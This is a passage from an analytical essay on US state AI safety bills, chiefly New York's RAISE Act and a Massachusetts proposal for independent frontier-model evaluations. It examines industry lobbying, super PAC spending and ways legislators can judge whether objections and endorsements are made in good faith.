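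| No benefit | Chamber of Progress: no "concrete benefit to public welfare" | Leading the Future: it would "fail to keep people safe" | Safety plans, incident reports and a release ban |

The campaign raised the same subjects as the letters but turned a general worry about innovation into a specific, false claim. The American Innovators Network reasoned that the $100 million threshold counted all of a company's research over its life. The network was right that the bill added up spending over time without a limit, but the bill counted only the final training run of each frontier model. An ordinary frontier model had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million by itself, so a startup that spent $2 million a year on small models would never get closer to the threshold.

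The network also warned that the law would apply to distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) costing $5 million. The bill did class such models as frontier models, but a company had no duties until its total spending on frontier models passed $100 million, which would take about twenty distilled models at that price. The Chamber of Progress went further and called the bill an "eviction notice" for New York's 9,000 AI startups. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied that none of those startups would have had to do anything.

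Some opponents appear to have been reading an old draft. The network warned that compliance could require external review, though legislators had already deleted the audit requirement. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) claimed that the bill would eliminate legal protections developers use to manage the risk of misuse by others. The early draft did void contract terms that shifted liability to customers, but the version legislators passed did not. It also limited developers' responsibility for misuse by others to cases where the misuse was foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented it.

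The complaint about vagueness was better founded, though NetChoice and the network objected to the wrong words. The bill defined critical harm with numbers but left the attorney general and the courts to interpret "unreasonable risk" and "appropriate safeguards". Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable".

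Bores told Transformer that he had sent leading AI companies a draft in 2024 and another that December, before introducing the bill. Some engaged in detail. He said that venture capital groups in California had declined to trade proposed wording and then became some of the bill's loudest opponents. If he is right, their refusal is stronger evidence of strategic opposition than the spending, because proposing an amendment costs almost nothing compared with a $250,000 lobbying contract. But Bores had a stake in the bill, and he didn't name the groups. He could settle the matter by publishing a list of who received each draft and what they sent back.

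### Did opposition ease once the text matched California's?

By December, AI companies and startups were suggesting that New York copy SB 53 more closely, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. Hochul did so, which gives an unusually clear test of the patchwork argument. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) calls the scopes of the two laws identical, apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's. San Francisco Public Press found that the industry-friendly provisions New York took from California's law matched the original text by about 95%.

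Some opponents were satisfied. Tech:NYC, the city's technology association, thanked Hochul and praised the coordination. Lapowsky's sources said the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's original wording to SB 53's, so the governor had gone further than it asked. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the signed law, according to Wikipedia's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

The American Innovators Network softened its position on the RAISE Act. In November, after SB 53 had become law, it and NetChoice were still pressing Hochul to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). After she signed it, the network thanked her in its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* for amendments that recognized the needs of "Little Tech", its name for startups, but still complained of a growing patchwork "for small developers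 to navigate".

That remaining complaint doesn't fit the law well. The amended text covers only frontier developers, and New York differs from California mainly in its reporting deadline, its new office, and its filings and fees for large developers. The gratitude is also odd. Under the June bill, a startup that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations for less than $100 million would have had no duties. According to the New York State Senate's text, the amendments dropped the cost condition, so the same startup must now publish basic information about its model and report serious incidents, although only large developers can be fined. The network may have cared more about the lower fines and the revenue threshold, or it may not have compared the texts closely.

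The network may also have eased off only because the fight was over. Tech:NYC's response is stronger evidence of good faith, because it praised the feature the industry had said it wanted.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores was also running for Congress in Manhattan, so his opponents could spend money against him in that race. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

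Leading the Future's first advertisement against Bores and the RAISE Act ran the same week Hochul sent back her rewrite, more than six months before the primary. Lapowsky suggested that the group may also have been trying to influence the governor, and one of her anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that it had scared Hochul. Hochul's spokesperson said that donations have no effect on government decisions. Both sides helped raise money for Hochul. Bores co-hosted a fundraiser that brought in nearly $250,000 for her, and Ron Conway, a principal backer of Leading the Future, helped her raise money in San Francisco.

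Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Groups that favor AI safety rules spent $19 million supporting him, by Rogelberg's count. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* attributes roughly $13 million to one network, Public First, which Anthropic helped fund.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026, to Assembly Member Micah Lasher, who took 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favorite and had help from a $10 million contribution by former New York City mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and he told the two AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

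The spending may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. But the safety groups then spent more than twice as much supporting him, so nobody can tell how much of his rise came from a backlash against the attacks.

### What the spending shows

A careful spender pays no more than the value of the outcome multiplied by the expected increase in its probability. Suppose Leading the Future's donors expected $8 million to make Bores's defeat 10 percentage points more likely. Defeating him must then have been worth at least $80 million to them. If they expected only 2 points, it must have been worth at least $400 million. These minimums depend on what the donors expected when they paid, so they hold even if the campaign backfired.

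Sums like these are hard to explain by New York's law alone, since its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Adam Kovacevich, who founded the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such groups are partly sending a signal to other politicians. For Leading the Future, the signal is that a legislator who pushes AI rules without the industry's input will become a target. This would explain why the group attacked the bill's author even though a co-sponsor was also in the race. Amending one bill is therefore unlikely to end this kind of opposition.

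The spending does not show that the opponents' arguments were false. Someone who sincerely believed that state laws would give China the lead in AI would also pay to stop them. If 30% of strategic opponents and 25% of sincere ones would fund such a campaign with this much at stake, the spending has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and raises the probability of strategic opposition from 50% to about 55%. If large spending did discredit an argument, it would discredit the safety groups' case more, since they outspent their opponents in New York. Nationally, the safety groups had spent nearly $28 million by late June, while groups favoring lighter rules had spent $22 million.

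A group that can afford lobbyists and millions of advertising views can also afford an estimate of what a bill would cost a typical startup. The American Innovators Network's campaign page warned of "crushing costs" but gave no figure, and a legislator can fairly be suspicious of that omission.

Leading the Future defends itself by saying it supports regulation but thinks Congress should lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Its co-founder Josh Vlasto said after the primary that it would keep backing candidates who want a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". The group also had a reason to oppose Bores that was unrelated to the final text of his bill, since he had said the law proved SB 53 was only a first step. Legislators can check the group's defense by asking whether the candidates it funds have voted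 for any federal duties on developers.

### Whose view does a donation express?

OpenAI and Anthropic were not involved in the race in the same way, although Rogelberg's article describes it as a fight between them. Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave to Leading the Future as an individual. OpenAI itself had asked New York to follow California and then supported the signed law, while Leading the Future kept attacking the law's author. Treating Brockman's donation as OpenAI's position would attribute to the company a view that contradicts its public statements.

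The donation is still relevant to judging OpenAI. Brockman helps run the company and would benefit if it faced fewer rules, and a company can gain from taking a friendly public position on regulation while a campaign opposes it. The best evidence would show whether OpenAI's lobbyists and the super PAC's staff shared plans, and whether the company publicly disagreed with the advertisements. Without that evidence, the donation shows what Brockman wanted but is only weak evidence of what OpenAI did.

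Andreessen Horowitz's case is simpler because the firm itself was a donor, so its letters can be compared directly with the super PAC's advertisements. Anthropic also gave company money to the groups supporting Bores, and it should answer for what they said. But another donor, Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged a further $3.5 million to help Bores. His pledge should not be attributed to Anthropic, just as Brockman's donation should not be attributed to OpenAI.

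## How are the tests run on a new bill, and on its supporters?

New York's bill was signed into law, so a reader can judge its opponents partly by what they did afterward. Legislators usually have to judge objections while a bill is still pending, as one was in Massachusetts in December 2026. The state Senate wanted outside evaluators to assess the most capable AI models for catastrophic risk every few months, which no state had yet required. Anthropic supported the rule, and OpenAI and Google opposed it.

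### The text and its progress

The rule is a small part of an economic development bill. The Senate version authorizes $575 million and contains 365 policy sections, according to MTF (2026), a taxpayers' research group. A vote on the whole bill is therefore weak evidence of a legislator's view of AI.

In early July, a joint committee was considering a version that would have required large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. On July 8, the House passed its bill by 148 votes to 2, with no frontier AI rules in it (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The Massachusetts Senate's draft, *Senate No. 3178*, included a chapter that closely resembles California's SB 53. It required published safety frameworks and incident reports within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million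 for later ones, but no audit. A July 23 amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), contained both an annual audit and the new evaluations. The Senate passed the bill with both requirements the next day.

| | Annual audit | Independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has the developer substantially complied with duties such as following its own framework? | How great is each type of catastrophic risk from the developer's models? |
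| Frequency | Once a year | At least every 120 days |
| Access | Materials the auditor reasonably needs | The same, plus the developer's most capable models |
| Publication | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | The evaluator publishes a redacted report |
| Similar duty in Illinois | Yes, from 2028 | No |

Both duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A catastrophe means at least 50 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The findings would be public, but the state couldn't use them to stop a company from developing AI (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*).

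The amendment has some drafting problems. A developer must update its own risk report at least every 180 days and hire an evaluator within 30 days of each report, but evaluations must also happen at least every 120 days. A developer that reports every 180 days would therefore need about four evaluations a year, while one that reports every 120 days would need only about three.

The starting dates also conflict. Evaluations could begin on January 1, 2027, although a newly covered developer gets 180 days. The attorney general would have a year from the law's effective date to produce a plan that includes standards for evaluators' qualifications, and developers would have 180 days to publish their first risk reports. An evaluator could therefore start work before the state had set those standards and before there was a risk report to review.

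On July 30 the two chambers appointed six negotiators to reconcile their bills. One was Senator Barry Finegold, who had sponsored the AI provisions. New rules let lawmakers hold formal sessions on such bills after July, according to Healy's *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* (2026). By December 3 the negotiators still had no agreement, and the bill will die unless both chambers pass a final text by January 5, 2027. Governor Maura Healey must also agree. She left the AI rules out of her own proposal, and NewBostonPost's *Maura Healey Calls For Federal AI Guardrails ‘Before It’s Too Late’* (2026) reported her call for federal regulation in September.

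If the rule disappears, the outcome alone won't show whether industry lobbying, the governor or a dispute over some unrelated section was responsible.

### OpenAI's objections

OpenAI wrote to the negotiating committee and to Finegold on August 18 and 19, asking Massachusetts to copy Illinois, according to Drecksler's *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). The company warned that "fragmented oversight" would be an "unhappy result", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

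OpenAI's most specific claim is that the reviews will slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks lawmakers fear. The text doesn't directly support this, because no clause makes a release wait for an evaluation. Evaluators would take up staff time, and a company might hold a model back after a bad evaluation, but supporters of the rule would welcome the second kind of delay.

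Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, told Ryan that an Illinois audit is like an annual car inspection, while Massachusetts would dismantle the engine and put it back together. He is right that the evaluators would look deeper, but a developer could keep selling its model throughout an evaluation, whereas a car can't run while its engine is in pieces.

Fowler also said that inconsistency "just means confusion". The audit clause in Massachusetts nearly matches the one in Illinois, so a developer could probably satisfy both with one audit. The evaluations are additional work, but they don't contradict anything in Illinois law. A developer that reports incidents within the 72 hours Illinois allows will also meet the 15-day deadline in Massachusetts. OpenAI's objection is therefore accurate about the burden but exaggerates the confusion.

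OpenAI named an alternative, an audit requirement that Illinois has already enacted. This is better evidence of good faith than a general call for federal action, but OpenAI gives up little by proposing it, since the company will need such an audit in Illinois from 2028 anyway. The Senate text already includes the audit alongside the evaluations, so in practice OpenAI is asking legislators to delete the evaluations.

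Negotiators could test OpenAI with a more precise offer. The bill lets a developer satisfy the state's incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal rule that the attorney general has recognized. Negotiators could extend that clause to evaluations, so that a federal evaluation of a model would count in Massachusetts. This would answer OpenAI's complaint about fragmented oversight. If the company still opposed the evaluations, it would probably be objecting to having them at all before a federal law exists.

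The forecast about slower releases can't be tested yet. Comparing Massachusetts with other states wouldn't help if OpenAI releases its models everywhere at once. The company could confidentially file its planned release dates with the attorney general before each evaluation begins, then report any that slipped and why.

OpenAI does well on consistency over the summer. On July 15, eight days before the amendment, Lehane wrote that states should not conduct "highly technical reviews that are better handled by federal experts". He also argued that consistent rules would get capable models to cyber defenders sooner. So OpenAI didn't invent either objection for this bill. The first objection fits the amendment imperfectly, because private evaluators would do the reviews and the state would only set standards for them.

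Two of OpenAI's other positions are harder to reconcile with its objections to the Massachusetts bill. In June it proposed that a federal center evaluate the most capable models before release, which could delay a release more than anything in the Massachusetts bill. Delay is therefore unlikely to be its main concern, though one federal test might be quicker than separate demands from many states. In September it endorsed a California bill on independent risk assessments. Legislators should ask OpenAI how those assessments differ from the evaluations it opposes in Massachusetts.

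Likelihood ratios can combine this evidence, though the numbers are again illustrative. Suppose a legislator starts with even odds that the opposition is strategic. The misdescribed effect on releases doubles the odds, and a real alternative halves them. Supporting audits in Illinois, California and Washington multiplies them by perhaps 0.6, because strategic objectors would do that less often. The result is odds of 0.6 to 1, or a probability of about 38%, so OpenAI more likely than not wants matching state laws, as it says. If it refused the federal-equivalence offer, the estimate would rise back above 50%.

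### Google and the trade associations

Google objects that no testing standards exist yet, which leaves results and compliance uncertain. This account comes from Drecksler's summary of The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, so a legislator should get Google's own letter before relying on the wording.

As reported, the objection describes the bill accurately. The attorney general's plan would set standards for who may evaluate models, but not for how to test them. Evaluators would follow their own guidelines, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation’s Toughest AI Safety Rules* (2026). Two competent evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

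Google's argument about compliance is less convincing. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer complies by hiring an independent evaluator, giving it access, answering its reasonable questions and linking to its report. A developer could still reasonably worry about how thorough an evaluation must be. The penalty clause adds to the uncertainty because it doesn't mention failing to hire an evaluator, although a developer that hired none would have no report to link to.

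No published account of Google's position specifies what would satisfy the company. Legislators could ask which body's standards Google would accept, and offer to start the evaluations six months after that body publishes its standards. They could also ask what outside evaluations, if any, Google agreed to when it signed the EU's code of practice. If Google has accepted outside evaluations in Europe without settled standards, it needs another reason to refuse them in Massachusetts.

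Google's claim can be restated as a forecast. If two evaluators assess the same type of risk in the same model during the law's first year, and their published ratings differ widely, Google was right that results would be uncertain. The amendment lets a developer hire several evaluators, so such comparisons are possible, but a developer has little reason to pay for them.

In other states, associations that represent Google have made similar arguments against audits. Those arguments fit both a sincere worry about standards and a preference for no outside checks. Google's objection is correct, but the evidence about its good faith is close to neutral.

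In their letter of July 1, the trade associations CCIA and SIIA (2026) opposed even the annual audit, arguing that no recognized standards, licenses or oversight existed for AI auditors. They were right, and their point was stronger than in Illinois, because the Massachusetts audits would have started six months after the letter. But they also warned that the burden would fall hardest on "small businesses and startups", even though they had already explained that only large frontier developers would need an audit.

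The associations did offer an alternative: they wanted Massachusetts to first study whether a system of independent verification was feasible, as Virginia had told a state agency to do. They listed four questions for the study, including whether qualified auditors exist and whether the state should license them. The Senate's amendment addresses two of the four by directing the attorney general to set qualification standards and explore licensing, but it goes ahead without waiting for the answers. The associations named no date or finding that would lead them to accept audits, so a legislator who ordered the study could not count on their support afterward.

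CCIA and SIIA's July 7 letter against a House amendment repeats their first letter almost word for word. Both letters say that "no credible or standardized ecosystem" exists for such audits, a phrase that also appears in NetChoice's *NC Testimony opposing Illinois SB 315* (2026). The three documents come from three associations but make the same argument, so a legislator should count it once. The argument is sound, but NetChoice (2026) overstated it by calling the Illinois audit an "impossible compliance burden", since developers there have until 2028 to prepare.

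The associations also oppose the audit that OpenAI recommends as the alternative to evaluations, so reports that "industry" wants the Illinois model describe only part of the industry.

| Objector | Is the claim correct? | Is the objection in good faith? | What would change the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Mostly wrong about delayed releases, right about extra work | Probably, as a wish for matching state laws | Its response to an offer to accept federal evaluations |
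| Google | Right that testing standards are missing, less so about compliance | Unclear | Its letter, and a starting date it would accept |
| CCIA and SIIA | Right about missing auditors' standards, wrong about small firms | Unclear, leaning toward strategic | A date or finding after which they would accept audits |

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Supporters of a bill can also give reasons that aren't their real ones. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how two very different groups supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales in the American South. Baptists thought drinking on Sunday was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, profited when the legal shops were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the bans, so the bootleggers could benefit without defending them in public.

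A rule backed by this kind of alliance may still be good, since what the bootleggers earned from the Sunday ban doesn't determine whether it reduced drinking. But the alliance suggests where to look for trouble. Believers tend to care about a rule's principle, while those who profit from it care about its details. A ban on Sunday sales suited bootleggers, but a ban on Sunday drinking would have driven away their customers. A legislator can therefore look for details that help one supporter but aren't needed for the rule's public purpose.

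In Massachusetts the believers are safety groups such as Encode and the Secure AI Project. Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, told The Information that the group had written to the negotiators in support. The evaluators are the clearest candidates for the bootleggers' role. Each large developer would have to hire them three or four times a year, and the attorney general's plan must provide money and other resources for new organizations that want to do the work. The amendment reduces this risk by requiring evaluators to disclose their funding and their other recent work for the developer, and by barring developers from tying payment to the result. A legislator should still ask any evaluator who testifies for the bill how much work it expects to win.

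Anthropic could belong to both groups, so its support for a bill could be both sincere and self-serving. Many of its staff may believe the rule would prevent disasters, and the company may also expect to bear the burden better than its rivals.

### The same tests on Anthropic

In a post that Ryan quotes, Anthropic calls the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The claim is mostly right about strength, since no other state requires evaluations of the models themselves, though New York and Illinois give developers less time to report incidents. It is wrong about clarity, because the proposal's schedules don't match and its penalty clause has a gap. Anthropic exaggerated in its own side's favor, as Wiener did in 2024.

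A legislator can run the test about alternatives on a supporter by proposing changes that keep the public benefit but remove the supporter's advantage. The amendment lets the attorney general arrange pooled funding for evaluators. Negotiators could require the largest developers to pay into such a fund in proportion to revenue, or give developers that had never commissioned an evaluation an extra six months. Neither change would weaken the evaluations for long. A company that wanted safety would probably accept both, while one that wanted to burden its rivals would resist them.

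Anthropic's advantage from compulsory evaluations may be small. Suppose an evaluation costs $2 million, and Anthropic already commissions two a year while a rival commissions none. Requiring four a year would add $4 million to Anthropic's annual costs and $8 million to the rival's. The $4 million difference is less than 1% of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers. Any commercial motive more likely concerns the published reports, which could help a company that expects to look safer than its competitors. Legislators could ask Anthropic how many outside evaluations it commissions now and what they cost.

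Its state policy head, Cesar Fernandez, says the bill raises safety standards "while ensuring that innovation is able to continue", a prediction as vague as the opponents' warnings about innovation. Supporters could base a better forecast on the amendment, which requires each evaluator to say whether it disagrees with the developer's own risk report. They could predict that by the end of 2028 at least one published evaluation will dispute a developer's rating or lead a developer to strengthen a safeguard. If neither happens, either the developers' reports were accurate or the evaluators weren't looking hard enough, and someone would have to investigate which.

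Anthropic's support is more consistent with its other 2026 positions, on Illinois's audits and on federal testing, than with the lighter rules it wanted in California in 2024. The company would also have to open its most capable models to the evaluators.

The record doesn't show who wrote the amendment. Anthropic had suggested changes to the Illinois bill, so it may well have done the same in Massachusetts. At an event in October, Finegold said that regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in. A photograph in Moberg (2026), *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*, shows Anthropic's and Axios's logos on the stage. Anthropic's logo suggests that it sponsored the event, but this is very weak evidence about the bill because the Senate had passed it more than two months earlier. The drafts that Finegold and his colleagues received before July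 23 would be much better evidence.

Anthropic's support is probably sincere and may also be profitable. That doesn't settle whether evaluations every 120 days are a good idea, and Google's point about standards is just as strong even if Anthropic is sincere.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains enough influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of it. In August 2026, Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that license drivers, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Amodei, who rarely uses X, responded there by defending the company's approach to regulation and to talking about AI risks.

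Sacks's comparison would be wrong for the Massachusetts bill, which doesn't require anyone's permission to release a model. It fits Anthropic's June proposal for federal testing better, because that proposal would let the government block a release. Kahn replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That addresses the worry that licensing would ruin AI companies, but not the worry that it would protect the leading ones from competition.

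*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) reports that a draft AI bill of Anthropic's leaked in October and that the backlash put the company on the defensive. The backlash alone is weak evidence of motive, since people who want no regulation and people who want stricter regulation could both dislike a company's draft. It is also normal for companies to send legislators proposed wording. A leaked draft is useful because it shows what a company asks for in private. A legislator should compare it clause by clause with what the company later says publicly, and ask about any clause that appears only in the private version.

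The public version came the next month, in Dario Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026). He proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to "AI leaders beg" (Axios, December 2026).

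Several parts of the plan would work against Anthropic's interests. As a company at the front of the field, Anthropic would be among the first to reach a much stronger model and have to wait, while its rivals could use the time to catch up. Government inspectors could also find faults at Anthropic as easily as elsewhere. A firm that wanted only to protect its lead would probably have left out the waiting period.

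Other parts could entrench the leading companies. Testing and inspection have fixed costs, which large firms can spread over more revenue. A power to block training could also fall hardest on a newcomer with no record of dealing with the agency. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to Axios (December 2026). Their agreement makes an advantage for Anthropic alone less likely, but it doesn't clear Amodei of the charge, because rules that protect all the leading companies from newcomers should appeal to all of them. Better evidence would come from the views of developers just below any threshold, open-source groups, and companies that plan to train a frontier model but haven't yet.

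Sacks should face the same tests. His charge of "regulatory capture" is a claim about purpose and influence, so he needs to point to a clause that serves Anthropic at the public's expense. If he named one, legislators could remove it and see whether Amodei still supported the bill. They could also ask Sacks which version of a binding federal duty he would accept. His answer matters as much as Amodei's because the administration he advises has tried to displace state AI laws. For now, his charge points to a real risk in any rule that large companies help write, but it is weak evidence that Amodei's stated reasons are false.

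### How the tests fail

Lobbyists can learn to pass all four tests. Once legislators reward objectors for offering alternatives, every trade group will offer one, preferably something cheap or unlikely to pass. Suppose 80% of good-faith objectors and 40% of strategic ones name an alternative today. Naming one then halves the odds that an objector is strategic. If strategic objectors learn to do it 80% of the time, naming one no longer changes the odds, and a legislator who keeps halving them will trust strategic objectors too much.

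Committees can guard against faked good faith by relying on conduct that a strategic opponent would be reluctant to imitate. Before amending a bill, a committee can get each organization's conditions for going neutral in writing and publish them. After the bill passes, staff can check whether the organization then asked for a delay or repeal. An organization that keeps its promise to go neutral gives up the chance to keep fighting the bill.

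Small objectors may fail to offer an alternative because they lack staff. A group of volunteer programmers or a rural hospital may spot a real fault but have no lawyer to draft a fix. Among large trade associations, 50% of strategic objectors and 10% of good-faith ones might offer no alternative, a ratio of 5. Among tiny groups, the figures might be 80% and 70%, a ratio of about 1.1, so silence is almost no evidence of strategic opposition. Committee lawyers can offer to draft the fix themselves and ask the group only whether it would solve the problem. The committee can expect a developer with $500 million in revenue to send a draft with its letter. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview of state, federal and industry proposals, could also help a small group point to existing wording it would accept.

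Private lobbying leaves no public record, so the tests may cover only what a company was willing to have quoted. OpenAI's August letters became known mainly through press reports, and meetings and phone calls with the negotiators may have mattered more. California's legislature withheld lobbying correspondence about SB 53, and its proposal to publish position letters would not cover conversations.

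Negotiators could keep a public log of who contacted them about each section and what change they requested. Where no rule requires such a log, a journalist can ask each company to publish its letters and draft amendments. A company knows what it asked for, so a refusal deserves suspicion. Journalists should make the same request of Anthropic and the safety groups.

Finally, people tend to favor their own side when they judge objections. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one supporting each position. Participants tended to find the study that agreed with them more convincing. A legislator who likes a bill will be tempted to treat an opponent's error as deliberate and an ally's as an honest mistake. Finegold, who sponsored the AI rules and is now negotiating over them, has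 an obvious reason to do this, and so does a House negotiator whose chamber left them out.

A committee can remove the names from letters before staff compare them with the bill's text. That works for checking accuracy and restating forecasts, but staff need to know who an organization is to check whether it has been consistent. For that check, two staffers who disagree about the bill can score the evidence separately and publish both scores. In 1984, Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston found a simpler way to reduce bias, which was to have people ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way had it reached the opposite result. Telling people to be fair did little. Before calling OpenAI's claim about delayed releases strategic, a supporter of the Massachusetts bill could ask what they would have called it if Anthropic had made it.
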